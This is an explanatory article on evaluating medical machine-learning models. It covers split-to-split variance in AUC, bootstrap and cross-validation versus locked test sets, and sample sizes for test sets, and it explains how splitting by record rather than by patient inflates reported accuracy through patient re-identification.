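Kucukakcali, Akbulut and Sarici (2026), in *Comparison of Internal Validation Strategies for Estimating Machine Learning Model Performance*, used 42 clinical variables to predict which patients with liver cancer would die within a year. Their public dataset had 165 patients, 63 of whom died in that time. Each 80/20 split left 33 patients for testing, about 13 of whom had died. They repeated the whole procedure, including the tuning, with six random seeds, and the AUC of a random forest ranged from 0.731 to 0.892. The first seed gave the highest AUC for all three kinds of model they tried, and on that split the random forest identified all 13 deaths. Researchers who used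 only the first split would have reported an AUC of 0.892 for the random forest, compared with an average of 0.792 over all six.

Hamou, Kernbach and colleagues (2026) found similar variation in a larger study, *Classification of recurrence status after surgical treatment of chronic subdural hemorrhage*. They tried to predict which patients would need another operation after surgeons had drained old blood from around the brain. Of their 564 patients, 170 needed one. Their 75/25 split put 142 patients in the test set, including 43 with recurrences, and the AUC was 0.688. They then refitted the model with the same settings on each of 20 new splits, and the AUC ranged from 0.640 to 0.804.

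Both studies used fairly few seeds. *Impact of train/test sample regimen on performance estimate stability of machine learning* (Singh, Pencina and colleagues, 2021) used 100 seeds on each of two sets of heart patients. The models predicted whether a patient would need a procedure to restore blood flow in the smaller set, and whether a patient would have a major cardiac event in the larger one. The table shows the results for logistic regression with 70/30 splits next to those of the other two studies.

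| Study | Patients | Test patients | Of these, with the outcome | Splits | Lowest to highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kucukakcali and colleagues, random forest | 165 | 33 | 13 | 6 | 0.731–0.892 |
| Hamou and colleagues, boosted trees | 564 | 142 | 43 | 20 | 0.640–0.804 |
| Singh and colleagues, smaller set | 681 | about 204 | about 112 | 100 | 0.726–0.853 |
| Singh and colleagues, larger set | 2,691 | about 807 | about 157 | 100 | 0.756–0.834 |

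A range tends to widen as researchers try more seeds, so the standard deviation, where available, is a fairer way to compare studies. It was 0.061 in the liver study and 0.041 in the haemorrhage study, which had four times as many test patients.

A reader can often predict this spread from one split. Hamou and colleagues gave an interval of 0.590 to 0.772 for their original AUC, which implies a standard error of about 0.046, close to the 0.041 they found by drawing 20 splits. Repeated splits usually understate the uncertainty a little because every test set comes from the same few hundred people.

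Small samples can also mislead researchers about why a score is high or low. An, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Radiomics machine learning study with a small sample size*, made 1,000 random 70/30 splits of brain scans from 258 patients with meningioma, a usually slow-growing tumour. The model had to tell low-grade tumours from high-grade ones. On one split, the AUC was 0.882 in cross-validation within the training set and 0.667 in the test set, which looks like overfitting. On another, with the same data and method, the figures were 0.709 and 0.911, which looks like a model that generalises very well. Plots of the patients suggested that in the first kind of split, the test patients fell on the wrong side of the boundary that separated the training patients well.

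The average AUC over the 1,000 test sets was 0.799, with a standard deviation of 0.045. When An and colleagues left out half of the patients, the average fell to 0.697 and the standard deviation rose to 0.073. On an easier task, telling two kinds of brain tumour apart, the average was 0.928, with a standard deviation of 0.038.

The split is rarely the main reason published scores differ. In *Comparative performances of machine learning algorithms in radiomics and impacting factors*, which covers ten datasets, the split accounted for 9% of the variation in performance, less than either the dataset or the choice of classifier. But luck in the split matters a lot when two models are only a point or two apart.

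Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-aware geometric Mamba network for breast tumor segmentation in 3D MRI*, measured the overlap between a deep network's outline of a tumour and an expert's, where 100% is perfect. On one 8:1:1 split of 161 patients, which leaves about 16 for testing, their network scored 70.34% and its nearest rival 69.35%. Over five random splits, their network's score had a standard deviation of 2.30 points, more than twice its lead. This spread alone does not settle whether the lead is due to chance, because both networks were tested on the same patients, and the difference between them should vary less than either score does. In a paired test of boundary accuracy, their network was narrowly better ($p = 0.047$), but they report no such test for overlap. On a second dataset, the rival had the higher overlap.

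### The case against random hold-out sets

Many medical statisticians think that researchers should usually not set aside a random test set. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues make this argument in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (BMJ, 2024), where they write that random splitting is "often erroneously perceived as a methodological strength". The training and test sets come from the same hospital, period and data collection, even though researchers often call them independent.

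Their main objection is that splitting is harmful when the dataset is small and unnecessary when it is very large. Splitting a small dataset leaves too few patients to build a good model and too few to test it. With a very large dataset, there is little overfitting to detect, so the score on the training data is already about right.

They illustrated this with CRASH-2, a trial of 20,207 trauma patients, of whom 3,089 died within 28 days. They fitted logistic regressions to predict death from 14 variables. Four were real predictors, such as age and blood pressure, and ten were noise that the models could overfit. A model fitted to all the patients had an AUC of 0.815. They then drew random subsets of between 200 and 10,000 patients, 500 at each size, and split each subset 70/30.

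With 200 patients, the split leaves 140 for fitting and 60 for testing. Only about 21 deaths are available to estimate the effects of 14 variables, and about nine to test the result. The training AUC was much too high, while the test AUC was on average below 0.815 and varied widely between subsets. A 90/10 split made the test AUC even more variable. As the subsets grew, the gap between the training and test AUCs shrank until it was negligible. Using all the patients and correcting the AUC with a bootstrap gave estimates closest to 0.815.

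The low average score on the test part is accurate, though, because a model built from 140 patients and ten useless variables is worse than one built from 20,207 patients. The experiment does show that splitting wastes patients, and that a score from 60 of them is nearly useless.

The other half of the dilemma holds only for simple models. A model with fourteen variables cannot memorise 10,000 patients, but a deep network can. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained deep networks that learned random labels perfectly. A deep network's training score may therefore be a very poor guide to its performance on new patients, however large the dataset is. Collins and colleagues accept that a split may still be necessary for deep learning, where repeated fitting takes too much computation, but they ask for very large training and test sets.

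They also warn that random splits make cheating easy. A researcher who dislikes the test score can change the seed and try again, and nobody reading the paper would know. Hamou and colleagues reported all 20 of their splits, but reporting only the best would have given an AUC of 0.804 instead of the typical 0.707.

### Using every patient: bootstrap and cross-validation

The bootstrap that Collins and colleagues recommend is different from resampling the test patients. It rebuilds the model many times to measure how much the building procedure overfits:

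1. Build the model on all the patients and compute its score on those same patients, which is called the apparent score.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of the same size from the patients, with replacement.
3. Build a new model on that sample, repeating every step, including the choice of variables and settings.
4. Score the new model on the bootstrap sample and on the original patients. The first score minus the second is an estimate of the optimism, the amount by which overfitting inflates a score.
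5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 500 times, average the optimism and subtract it from the apparent score.

If the apparent AUC is 0.84 and the average optimism is 0.05, the corrected AUC is 0.79. The final model uses data from every patient, with none held out for testing.

This version overestimates the accuracy of models that memorise. If two diagnoses are equally common, a model that gets every training patient right and guesses on everyone else has an apparent accuracy of 100% but an accuracy of 50% on new patients. A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original patients at least once, so in step 4 the bootstrap model gets those right plus half of the other 37%, for a total of about 82%. The estimated optimism is therefore 18 points instead of 50, and the corrected accuracy is 82%. An and colleagues and Singh and colleagues used another version, which scores each bootstrap model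 only on the patients missing from its sample. This removes the problem, but the score is slightly pessimistic because each model learns from fewer distinct patients.

Cross-validation also uses every patient for testing, and Collins and colleagues say that it often performs about as well as the bootstrap. If the developer has settings to tune, the cross-validation has to be nested. Kucukakcali and colleagues used five folds and, in each round, tried 15 combinations of settings by a further five-fold cross-validation within the training folds. The random forest's AUC over all 165 patients was 0.784 (interval 0.711 to 0.851), compared with 0.892 (0.776 to 0.979) from the single split. The researchers point out that the nested interval is narrower largely because it covers 165 test patients instead of 33.

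The two approaches also differ in how much their results depend on the seed. Singh and colleagues' logistic regression on the smaller heart dataset scored between 0.726 and 0.853 over 100 seeds with a 70/30 split. The range narrowed to 0.783–0.802 with ten-fold cross-validation and to 0.791–0.797 when the ten-fold cross-validation was repeated ten times. Resampling takes more computing time, but not enough to rule it out on datasets like these. Singh and colleagues' random forest took under two seconds for a split, 26 seconds for repeated cross-validation and about two minutes for 500 bootstrap rounds.

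A cross-validated score can be stable across seeds and still be inaccurate. It is stable because every seed uses the same 681 people for testing. If those people happen to be unusually easy to classify, all 100 seeds will give similarly inflated scores. An interval around the score still has to reflect the small sample of 681.

An and colleagues found that no resampling method in the training set could predict the test score when the split was bad. In the ten splits with the worst disagreement, nested cross-validation overestimated the test AUC by about 0.17 and the bootstrap by about 0.13. But they chose those ten from 1,000 splits because the gap was so large. The test score in such splits is a fluke, so we shouldn't expect a sound method to predict it.

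### How many test patients are enough?

To estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within five percentage points either way, a team needs roughly $0.8 \times 0.2 \times (1.96/0.05)^2$, or about 246, diseased test patients. If one patient in ten has the disease, the test set needs 2,460 patients, which at a 15% test share requires a dataset of 16,400. Accepting a margin of ten points either way reduces the requirement to about 62 diseased patients.

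A rule of thumb often used for risk models is to have at least 100 test patients with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015, *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*). The liver study's test set had 13 such patients and the haemorrhage study's had 43.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider such rules a starting point only, because the right number depends on the model and on the patients. They give formulas for tests on new patients, and the one for AUC applies equally well to a hold-out set. For a true AUC of $C$, $N$ test patients and a share $\phi$ with the outcome, the standard error is about

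$$\sqrt{\frac{C(1-C)\left[1 + \left(\frac{N}{2}-1\right)\left(\frac{1-C}{2-C} + \frac{C}{1+C}\right)\right]}{N^2\,\phi(1-\phi)}}$$

and the 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide. For Hamou and colleagues' test set, with an AUC of 0.707, the formula gives a standard error of 0.047, so they could have foreseen most of the spread in their 20 splits before fitting anything.

Riley and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which patients in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate. They expected an AUC of 0.77 and deterioration in 43% of patients. An AUC interval no wider than 0.1 requires 347 patients. Checking calibration, which is whether the predicted risks match what happens, takes more. They needed 949 patients, 408 of whom deteriorate, to estimate the calibration slope, which shows whether the predictions are too extreme or not extreme enough. The 100-event rule would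 have required only 233 patients. In their simulations, a perfectly calibrated model tested on only 100 patients could look badly calibrated. Among people with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about zero to 30%.

### Why a locked test set survives

The statisticians' advice suits models that take seconds to fit. The nested cross-validation in the liver study needed at least 380 fits for each type of model. If a deep network takes a day to train, the same design would take over a year on one machine.

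A study can compromise between one fit and 380. Kuang and colleagues trained their network on five different splits, using a single graphics card. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), on detecting leukaemia, uses three folds that share no patients and trains each network with three seeds per fold, or nine times in all. The standard deviation over the three seeds reflects only the randomness of training, such as the network's starting weights. It does not show how the score would change with different patients, so it cannot replace a confidence interval.

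A hold-out set also tests the actual model that a hospital would use, whereas bootstrapping and cross-validation test the procedure that produced it. In the liver study, the final random forest was refit on all 165 patients, and nobody has tested it on new patients. This hardly matters for a stable method with plenty of data, but it matters more for a network whose behaviour may change from one training run to the next.

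The other argument for a hold-out set is that people often get resampling wrong. A developer who chooses variables on the whole dataset and then cross-validates has already let the test folds influence the model. A developer who tunes on the same folds and reports the best average introduces the selection bias that Cawley and Talbot measured. The intervals can also be wrong. In Singh and colleagues' results, one run of ten-fold cross-validation gave a logistic regression an AUC of 0.802 with an interval of 0.769 to 0.835. Repeating it ten times gave 0.797 with an interval of 0.787 to 0.808, about three times narrower, although no patients had been added. The calculation counted each patient's ten predictions as ten patients, which shrinks an interval by the square root of ten, or 3.2.

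This mistake can be avoided by keeping all of a person's repeated predictions together when resampling, as *Machine-Learning-Assisted Risk Stratification for Tuberculosis Infection in High-Risk Groups Receiving Immunosuppressive Therapy* describes. Doing so made the AUC intervals about 2.6 times wider than the naive calculation did. In the group of 71 patients with rheumatic diseases, nine of whom were infected, the correct interval ran from 0.520 to 0.824.

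A locked test set makes such errors less likely, provided that somebody draws it once, before any modelling, and the developers test on it only once, at the end. Ideally, they do not have the test data until then. Locking the test set also addresses the complaint about changing seeds, because a team that has committed to one split cannot try others and choose the one with the best result. With resampling, however, developers can quietly rerun a cross-validation with new settings or a different number of folds as often as they like.

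A small test set still gives an imprecise estimate. The hospital team has 100 patients, about 20 of them diseased, so a locked 15% test set would contain three diseased patients. Cross-validation by patient would test all 20. If the program recognised 16 of them, the interval for sensitivity would be 58% to 92%, which is wide but much narrower than one based on three patients. A team with 50,000 patients and a network that takes a week to train has less reason to cross-validate. If one patient in ten is diseased, its 15% test set contains 750 diseased patients, enough to measure sensitivity to within about three percentage points on new patients from the same source.

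## How can a model score well by recognising patients instead of disease?

That precision is useful only if the test patients are new to the model. Suppose the hospital team splits its 1,000 retinal photographs by record, and ten of them belong to a woman with diabetic retinopathy. Seven of hers go into the training set, one into the validation set and two into the test set. All ten show the same branching pattern of blood vessels and have the same diagnosis.

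During training, the weights shift towards any feature that lowers the error on her seven training photographs. The tiny haemorrhages that mark the disease would lower it. So would the shape of her blood vessels, because nobody else in the dataset has it and its label is always "diseased". Once the network has linked this vessel pattern to the label, it can classify her two test photographs correctly from the pattern alone, without having stored her name.

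Researchers call this identity confounding. It can happen when one person's records resemble each other more than they resemble other people's, the diagnosis is the same across those records, and the split divides them between the training and test sets. The shortcut is also easy to learn. About 20 of the team's 100 patients have the disease, so a network that learned those 20 patients' vessel patterns and called everyone else healthy would get nearly every test photograph right, but it would miss the disease in every new patient.

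### Four people and their walking speed

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an imaginary study of four people. Two are healthy and always walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second respectively. The other two have Parkinson's disease, which tends to slow people down, and always walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person supplies ten records, and the program has to diagnose Parkinson's from speed alone.

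In a patient-level test, the program learns from three of the people and predicts whether the fourth has Parkinson's. The natural rule is that slow walkers have the disease. That rule is right about the fast healthy person and the slow patient but wrong about the slow healthy person and the fast patient, so its accuracy is about 50%, no better than chance.

In a record-level test, the program can predict one record of the slow healthy person from that person's nine other records, all at 0.4 metres per second and all labelled healthy. Neither patient walks at that speed, so the prediction is correct. The same is true for the other three people, so the accuracy is 100%. The program has in effect learned a list of four speeds, each with a diagnosis. The list cannot be used to diagnose a fifth person who walks at 0.5, because that speed is equally close to the two nearest entries, a healthy 0.4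 and a Parkinson's 0.6.

### How often a test record has a sibling in training

Call the other records of the same patient a record's siblings. If every patient supplies $k$ records, a test record has $k-1$ siblings. Each sibling lands in the training set with probability $f$, the training share, and misses it with probability $1-f$. In a large dataset the siblings land almost independently of each other, so the chance that all of them miss the training set is $(1-f)^{k-1}$. Therefore

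$$P(\text{at least one sibling in training}) \approx 1-(1-f)^{k-1}.$$

| Records per patient | 50% for training (two folds) | 70% for training | 90% for training (ten folds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 3 | 75% | 91% | 99% |
| 5 | 94% | 99.2% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 99.998% | practically 100% |

If a dataset has one photograph of each eye and a 70/15/15 split assigns photographs at random, about 70% of the test photographs have the same patient's other eye in the training set. In cross-validation, this overlap grows with the number of folds because each model trains on a larger share of the data. When one record is left out at a time, every patient with more than one record has their other records in the training set when one of them is tested.

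In real datasets $k$ varies, and the average should be over records, not patients. If half the patients have one record each and the other half have nine, the second half supplies 90% of the records. About 90% of test records then share a patient with a training record, even though half the patients have no second record to leak.

The formula only counts opportunities. Whether a model can use them depends on how recognisable the patients are.

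### A real dataset and an artificial one

Saeb and colleagues first measured the effect on public data from 30 volunteers who carried a smartphone while sitting, standing, lying down, walking, and going up and down stairs. The phone's motion sensors supplied 10,299 records, about 343 per person. Each record contained 561 features from a 2.56-second window, and the task was to identify the activity. They used random forests of 50 trees, tried 2, 10 and 30 volunteers with 2, 10 and 30 folds, and repeated the procedure 100 times with new random draws.

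When a random forest was trained on one volunteer and tested on another, its error was 27%. With all 30 volunteers in two folds, the patient-level error fell to 9%, and with 30 folds it levelled off at about 7%. The record-level error was about 2% with only two volunteers and hardly changed with more volunteers or folds. Even with two folds, a test window had on average about 171 other windows from the same volunteer in the training data, so extra data could add little. A team with two volunteers could therefore have reported 98% accuracy for a program that is about 73% accurate on a new person.

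This is patient-level leakage without identity confounding. Every volunteer did all six activities, so knowing who is carrying the phone doesn't reveal whether that person is sitting or walking. The forest does better because it has already seen how that person sits and walks. In a diagnostic study, each person usually has one label, so recognising the person is enough to predict it.

For the diagnostic case, Saeb and colleagues generated artificial data and controlled how distinctive each person was. They built each feature value in a record from four parts:

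$$\text{feature value} = 0.5\,D + b\,P + c\,R + 0.1\,G$$

- $D$ is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, so the disease raises every feature by one unit.
- $P$ is a person's own random offset for that feature. It stays the same in all of the person's records, so $b$ sets how much people differ from each other.
- $R$ is a random number drawn afresh for every record, so $c$ sets how much one person's records vary.
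- $G$ is a random shift in each feature that everyone shares. With a weight of only 0.1, it hardly matters.

All the random numbers came from a standard normal distribution. Each person had 100 records of ten features, half of the people had the disease, and the number of people ranged from 4 to 32. Saeb and colleagues varied $b$ and $c$ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. For each combination, they trained a random forest on half of the data and tested it on the other half, splitting either by record or by person, and averaged the results of ten runs. They also generated ten new people, who were not used in training, and treated the error on them as the true error.

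In the extreme case where $b = 2$ and $c = 0$, all 100 records of a person are identical. Under a record-level split, nearly every test record has exact copies in the training data, so the forest makes almost no mistakes. For a new person, the best possible rule is to average the ten features and choose the group whose mean is closer. Even this rule is wrong about 21% of the time, because people's own offsets often outweigh the effect of the disease.

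In the simulations, patient-level and record-level splits both gave low errors when $b$ and $c$ were small, because the disease dominated the features. With few people, raising $b$ greatly increased the patient-level error but did not change the record-level error. With 32 people, it increased both, but the record-level error was still lower. The patient-level error stayed close to the true error as the number of people changed, while the record-level error was far below it.

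The gap between record-level and patient-level error shrank as Saeb and colleagues added more people. They explain that it is harder for a random forest to tell people apart when there are more of them. The gap also shrank in the smartphone data, from 25 percentage points to seven with two folds, but there the record-level error stayed at 2% and the patient-level error fell because the forest had learned from a wider range of people.

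Saeb and colleagues also found record-level splits in almost half of the published studies they reviewed. A commentary on their paper, *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, disputes that a patient-level split is always a valid replacement.

### A good score with no disease in the data

If identity confounding is real, a model should be able to score well on data that contain no information about the disease. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) simulates this case with features that differ from person to person but have no relation to the diagnosis. Under a record-level split, a random forest still reached an AUC of 0.89.

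The same paper offers a way to detect the problem in real data. The researcher shuffles the diagnoses among the people, giving all of a person's records the same new label, which breaks any link between the data and the disease. A model that relies on signs of the disease should then drop to an AUC of about 0.5. A model that recognises people will score about as well as before, because it can match a familiar person to an arbitrary label as easily as to a true one. In the simulation, nearly half of the shuffles scored at least as high as the 0.89 obtained with the real diagnoses (p = 0.474).

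*Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* applied this test to recordings of children's movements. The researchers first trained classifiers on a record-level split to identify the child instead of the diagnosis, and these got every record right. Shuffling the diagnoses then confirmed that recognising the children was inflating the record-level accuracy.

The most direct demonstration comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, used recordings from 63 people, 33 of whom had major depression. They cut the recordings into 8,267 two-second segments and described each one mainly by the signal strength in five frequency bands at each electrode. They trained a classifier to identify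 the person each segment came from, without giving it any diagnoses. When they looked up the diagnoses of the people it identified, these separated depressed from healthy people perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000.

An ordinary depression classifier had an AUC of 0.9996 when Ugail and colleagues split the recording segments at random, and 0.939 when they split by person. The recordings therefore seem to contain something related to depression, but the first figure doesn't show how much, because recognising people would have been enough to produce it. The inflated score also varied less over ten repeats, with a standard deviation of 0.0004 against 0.045 for the patient-level score, so a team that chose the method with steadier results would have chosen the wrong one.

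### How well medical data identify people

This also happens with data other than EEG. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* notes that models can often identify a person from a stream of phone or wearable data, and compares such data to fingerprints. Privacy researchers have measured how well this works for several common kinds of medical record.

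Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature*, trained networks on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. One network judged whether two X-rays showed the same person, with an AUC of 0.994 for people who were not in its training data. A second network searched for the image most similar to a given X-ray. That image came from the same patient 99.6% of the time, and 97.6% of the time when the X-rays were shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers.

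Scagnetto (*ECG Biometrics with ArcFace-Inception*, 2026) ran the same kind of search on a much larger scale with electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, using recordings made at least 30 days apart. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (*Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, 2026) ran the search on brain scans. The table shows how often the closest match was the right person.

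| Study | Records | Searched among | Closest match is the right person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packhäuser and colleagues | Chest X-rays | 25,596 images | 99.6% |
| Scagnetto | ECGs, Trieste | about 20,700 people | 95% |
| Scagnetto | ECGs, Boston | 63,895 people | 83% |
| Scagnetto | ECGs, Atlanta | 118,756 people | 69% |
| Bajar and colleagues, best of five networks | Brain MRI | 150 people | 92% |
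| Bajar and colleagues, best of five networks | Brain MRI | 69 people | 99% |

Even identifying the right patient for 69% of recordings would inflate a diagnostic score a lot. Suppose half of the patients have a condition that never changes between recordings. A model that identifies the right patient for 69% of the recordings and guesses at random for the rest would get about 84% of the diagnoses right without using any sign of heart disease.

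In Scagnetto's results, recognising patients became harder only slowly as the dataset grew. With seven recordings per person, the success rate fell from 92% among 500 people to 88% among 7,000. With two recordings per person, it fell from 75% to 66%. Adding thousands of patients therefore weakens the shortcut, as Saeb and colleagues argued, but the number of recordings per patient mattered more here.

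Tables of numbers can identify people too. *Verification and Identification in ECG biometric on large-scale* (Scagnetto, 2026) replaced the full heart signal with 13 standard measurements, such as heart rate and the length of the intervals between waves. Using only these measurements, the right person ranked first among about 20,000 people 35% of the time, compared with 81% for the full signal.

The X-ray and ECG networks were trained to identify people, so those results may not apply to disease classifiers, which are not trained to do that. Bajar and colleagues partly addressed this objection by testing five existing encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. None of the five had been trained to identify people, and the researchers left them unchanged. For each brain scan, they looked for the most similar list of numbers among all the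 other scans.

In the set of 150 people, a random guess would identify the right patient less than 1% of the time. The best encoder identified the patient in 92% of the scans, and one trained only on ordinary photographs did so in 82%. An encoder built to outline organs was right for only 14% of the scans in that set, but for 78% in the set of 69 people, who had more scans each. Developers often build a disease classifier by adding a small network on top of an encoder like these, and in most cases that network would receive plenty of information about who the patient is.

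### What gives the patient away

Two records of one person can match because they are almost the same image, because they come from the same machine on the same day, or because the person's body is recognisable. These causes usually occur together, but the distinction matters because the obvious fixes don't address all of them.

**Near-duplicates.** Neighbouring slices of a scan lie a few millimetres apart and look almost alike, as do consecutive heartbeats. A model could match them even if everybody had the same anatomy. Bajar and colleagues cite a 2026 critique by Engelmann and colleagues, which attributes some earlier claims about re-identifying patients to near-identical images rather than to anything special about the networks. Some developers delete duplicate files before splitting. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images*, a study of rare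 neurological diseases, did so by comparing digital checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents. The paper notes that this catches only exact copies. Adjacent slices, recompressed versions and other images of the same patient stay in the dataset. The classifier made no errors on the test images, but the dataset had no patient identifiers, so the study could not rule out that images of the same patient were in both the training and test sets.

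**Shared machine, stain or session.** Records from one visit have more in common than the patient. The scanner adds its own noise, the electrodes sit in the same places, and a laboratory often stains all the slides from one operation in the same batch. Ganz, Ammeling and colleagues (2025), in *Re-identification from histopathology images*, found that fairly simple networks could re-identify patients from microscope images of tissue, and a shared stain may well contribute to such results. Packhäuser and colleagues suspected that the hospital's way of anonymising their X-rays could have left a pattern that follows a patient from one image to the next. The closest match was still right 94% and 88% of the time on collections from other sources, which suggests that such patterns were not the main cue.

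It can be hard to tell which features a model uses to recognise a patient. Gaspar Alves, Gorgi Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Fingerprinting Subject Re-Identification in 3D-MRI and 2D-X-Ray*, matched brain tumour scans to the right one of 100 patients 99% of the time. Each patient's scans were different types of MRI image of the same brain in nearly the same position, so the network could have used the anatomy, the tumour or the position of the head. The researchers developed the method to find patients who appear in more than one public dataset, because pooling such datasets can put the same person in both training and test data under two different patient IDs.

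Ugail and colleagues could separate the effect of the session from that of the person because 15 people in one of their datasets had four EEG sessions over 199 days. A classifier trained on part of the first session identified them in the rest of that session with 98.7% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to about 81% six days later and 75% after 199 days, where chance would give about 7%. Most of the drop came within the first week, so it probably reflects things like electrode placement and the person's state that day. The accuracy that remained after 199 days must come from something more lasting.

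Some personal traits last for years. Packhäuser and colleagues' network recognised 97% of same-patient pairs of X-rays taken less than a year apart and 86% of pairs taken twelve years apart. New disease in the later image made almost no difference. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the network highlighted the ribs and the outline of the lungs. Heart recordings change faster. In Scagnetto's search among about 14,500 people, the success rate fell from 79% when the two recordings were a year apart to 64% when they were five years apart.

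*Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures* (Sharma, Pölönen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether anatomy alone can identify a patient. The study used two brain scans of each of 227 people, one from an older 1.5-tesla scanner and one from a newer 3-tesla scanner, usually taken one to three years apart. Standard software aligned every brain to the same template, evened out the brightness and removed the skull. Sharma and colleagues then compared the images point by point, without training a model. Their best measures separated same-person pairs from different-person pairs without error, even though 35 of the people had moved to a worse stage of cognitive decline between the scans.

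This is why cleaning the records can't solve the problem by itself. Deleting near-copies still leaves features shared by records from the same session, and spacing the records weeks apart, as Scagnetto did, still leaves identifying anatomy such as the ribs and the folds of the brain. A patient-level split leaves the test patients' features just as distinctive, but the model hasn't been trained to link those features to a diagnosis.

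## How much does splitting by record inflate reported results?

Researchers measure the inflation by training the same kind of model on the same data twice, once with a record-level split and once with a patient-level split. The gap between the two test scores is an estimate of how much the record-level score is raised by testing on patients who also appear in the training data. On scans, microscope images and brain recordings, the gap has ranged from almost nothing to about 47 percentage points of accuracy, with several results close to 30.

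Published figures for the gap are easy to misread because researchers use "%" for both percentage-point differences and relative increases. An accuracy that rises from 60% to 90% has gained 30 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 50%. Some researchers measure the gap on a scale other than accuracy.

The gap is also only an estimate of the true inflation, which is the record-level score minus the same trained model's accuracy on new patients. Most researchers don't measure that accuracy and use the patient-level score instead, which works as long as the two are close.

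### Slices of brain scans

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan of the head is a three-dimensional picture. Many developers cut it into flat slices and have a network classify each slice separately, which turns a few hundred people into thousands of records. In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) measured how the test score changes when slices of one brain fall on both sides of the split. They kept eight slices from each person's scan, so 200 people supplied 1,600 records. They adapted three image networks, two versions of VGG16 and one ResNet-18, to tell patients from healthy people, and tuned and tested them by nested cross-validation.

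The Alzheimer's disease experiments used 100 patients and 100 healthy people from each of two public collections, OASIS and ADNI. Average accuracy across the three networks on the OASIS slices was 67% with a patient-level split and 97% with a record-level split. On the ADNI slices, it was 68% with a patient-level split and 96% with a record-level split.

The results for Parkinson's disease are more alarming. The networks had to distinguish newly diagnosed patients from healthy people in two separate datasets, one with 100 of each from the public PPMI collection and the other with 17 of each from Versilia in Italy. With patient-level splits, accuracy averaged 48% on PPMI and 49% on Versilia, no better than chance. With record-level splits, it averaged 95% on both. A team that split by slice could have reported 95% accuracy for networks that had found no usable sign of the disease.

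Yagis and colleagues report that splitting by slice inflated accuracy by 30% for OASIS, 29% for ADNI, 48% for PPMI and 55% for Versilia. These figures are percentage points and roughly match the largest gap among the three networks on each dataset. The average gaps are 30, 27, 47 and 46 points. The 55-point gap comes from one version of VGG16, which scored 98% with a slice-level split and 43% with a patient-level split on the 34 people from Versilia. Guessing would score about 50% on this evenly balanced two-way choice, so chance in such a small dataset probably accounts for several points of that gap.

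They also drew ten random subsets of 34 people from OASIS, a sixth of the patients. Patient-level accuracy fell from 67% to 55%, as expected with so little training data, but record-level accuracy rose from 97% to 99%. Splitting by record therefore made the networks appear to improve with less data.

Yagis and colleagues began their study because of a suspicious result. Hon and Khan had reported an accuracy of up to 96.25% for a VGG16 network on 200 people from OASIS. Using the same scans and similar networks, Yagis and colleagues got 66% when they split by patient and 94% to 97% when they split by slice. Hon and Khan's published source code also suggested a slice-level split. This is a rare case where we know roughly what a published accuracy should have been, about 66%.

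Yagis and colleagues' patient-level scores may be a little low, though, because ResNet-18 severely overfitted. It classified every training slice correctly but only 69% of the OASIS test slices, and they concede that reducing the overfitting might have narrowed the gap. Wen and colleagues' *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (2019) reported a smaller gap with more people. According to Yagis and colleagues, Wen's group used ADNI scans of 336 patients and 330 healthy people and got a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 79% when splitting by patient and 100% when splitting by slice, a gap of 21 points. The 2019 paper also lists a 2018 study in which Bäckström and colleagues leaked data on purpose to see the effect.

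These numbers are out of date as a measure of how well AI can recognise Alzheimer's disease, since the networks date from the mid-2010s. They are still good evidence about the effect of the split, because only the split changed between the two scores.

### Repeat scans of the same person

A 3D network takes a whole scan as one record, so its developers cannot scatter slices of one scan across the split. But people in long-running studies come back for more scans. Rumala (2023), in *How You Split Matters*, trained a 3D version of DenseNet121, a standard image network, on 350 ADNI scans of 111 people. The network had to sort the scans into healthy, mildly impaired and Alzheimer's disease, so guessing would give 33%. Rumala enlarged the dataset to 900 scans by adding flipped and slightly rotated copies, and compared three ways of dividing it into five folds:

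- **By patient.** All scans of one person go into the same fold.
- **By scan.** Scans from different visits by one person may go into different folds.
- **After copying.** Rumala made the altered copies first and split afterwards, so that copies of a single scan could also end up in different folds.

Rumala then tested the trained networks on 26 people whose data had not been used in the cross-validation, a step most studies of this kind omit.

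| How Rumala split the scans | Accuracy in cross-validation | Accuracy on 26 new people |
|---|---|---|
| By patient | 67% | 42% |
| By scan | 97% | 39% |
| After copying | 81% | 40% |

In cross-validation, the networks from the split by scan scored 30 points higher than those from the split by patient. On new people they were slightly less accurate, at 39% compared with 42%, though that difference could easily be chance. Their cross-validation score overstated their accuracy on new people by almost 59 points, about twice the gap between the two splits. With a second type of MRI image, T2-weighted, the cross-validation scores were 93% by scan and 62% by patient, but Rumala had no scans of that type from new people to test the networks on.

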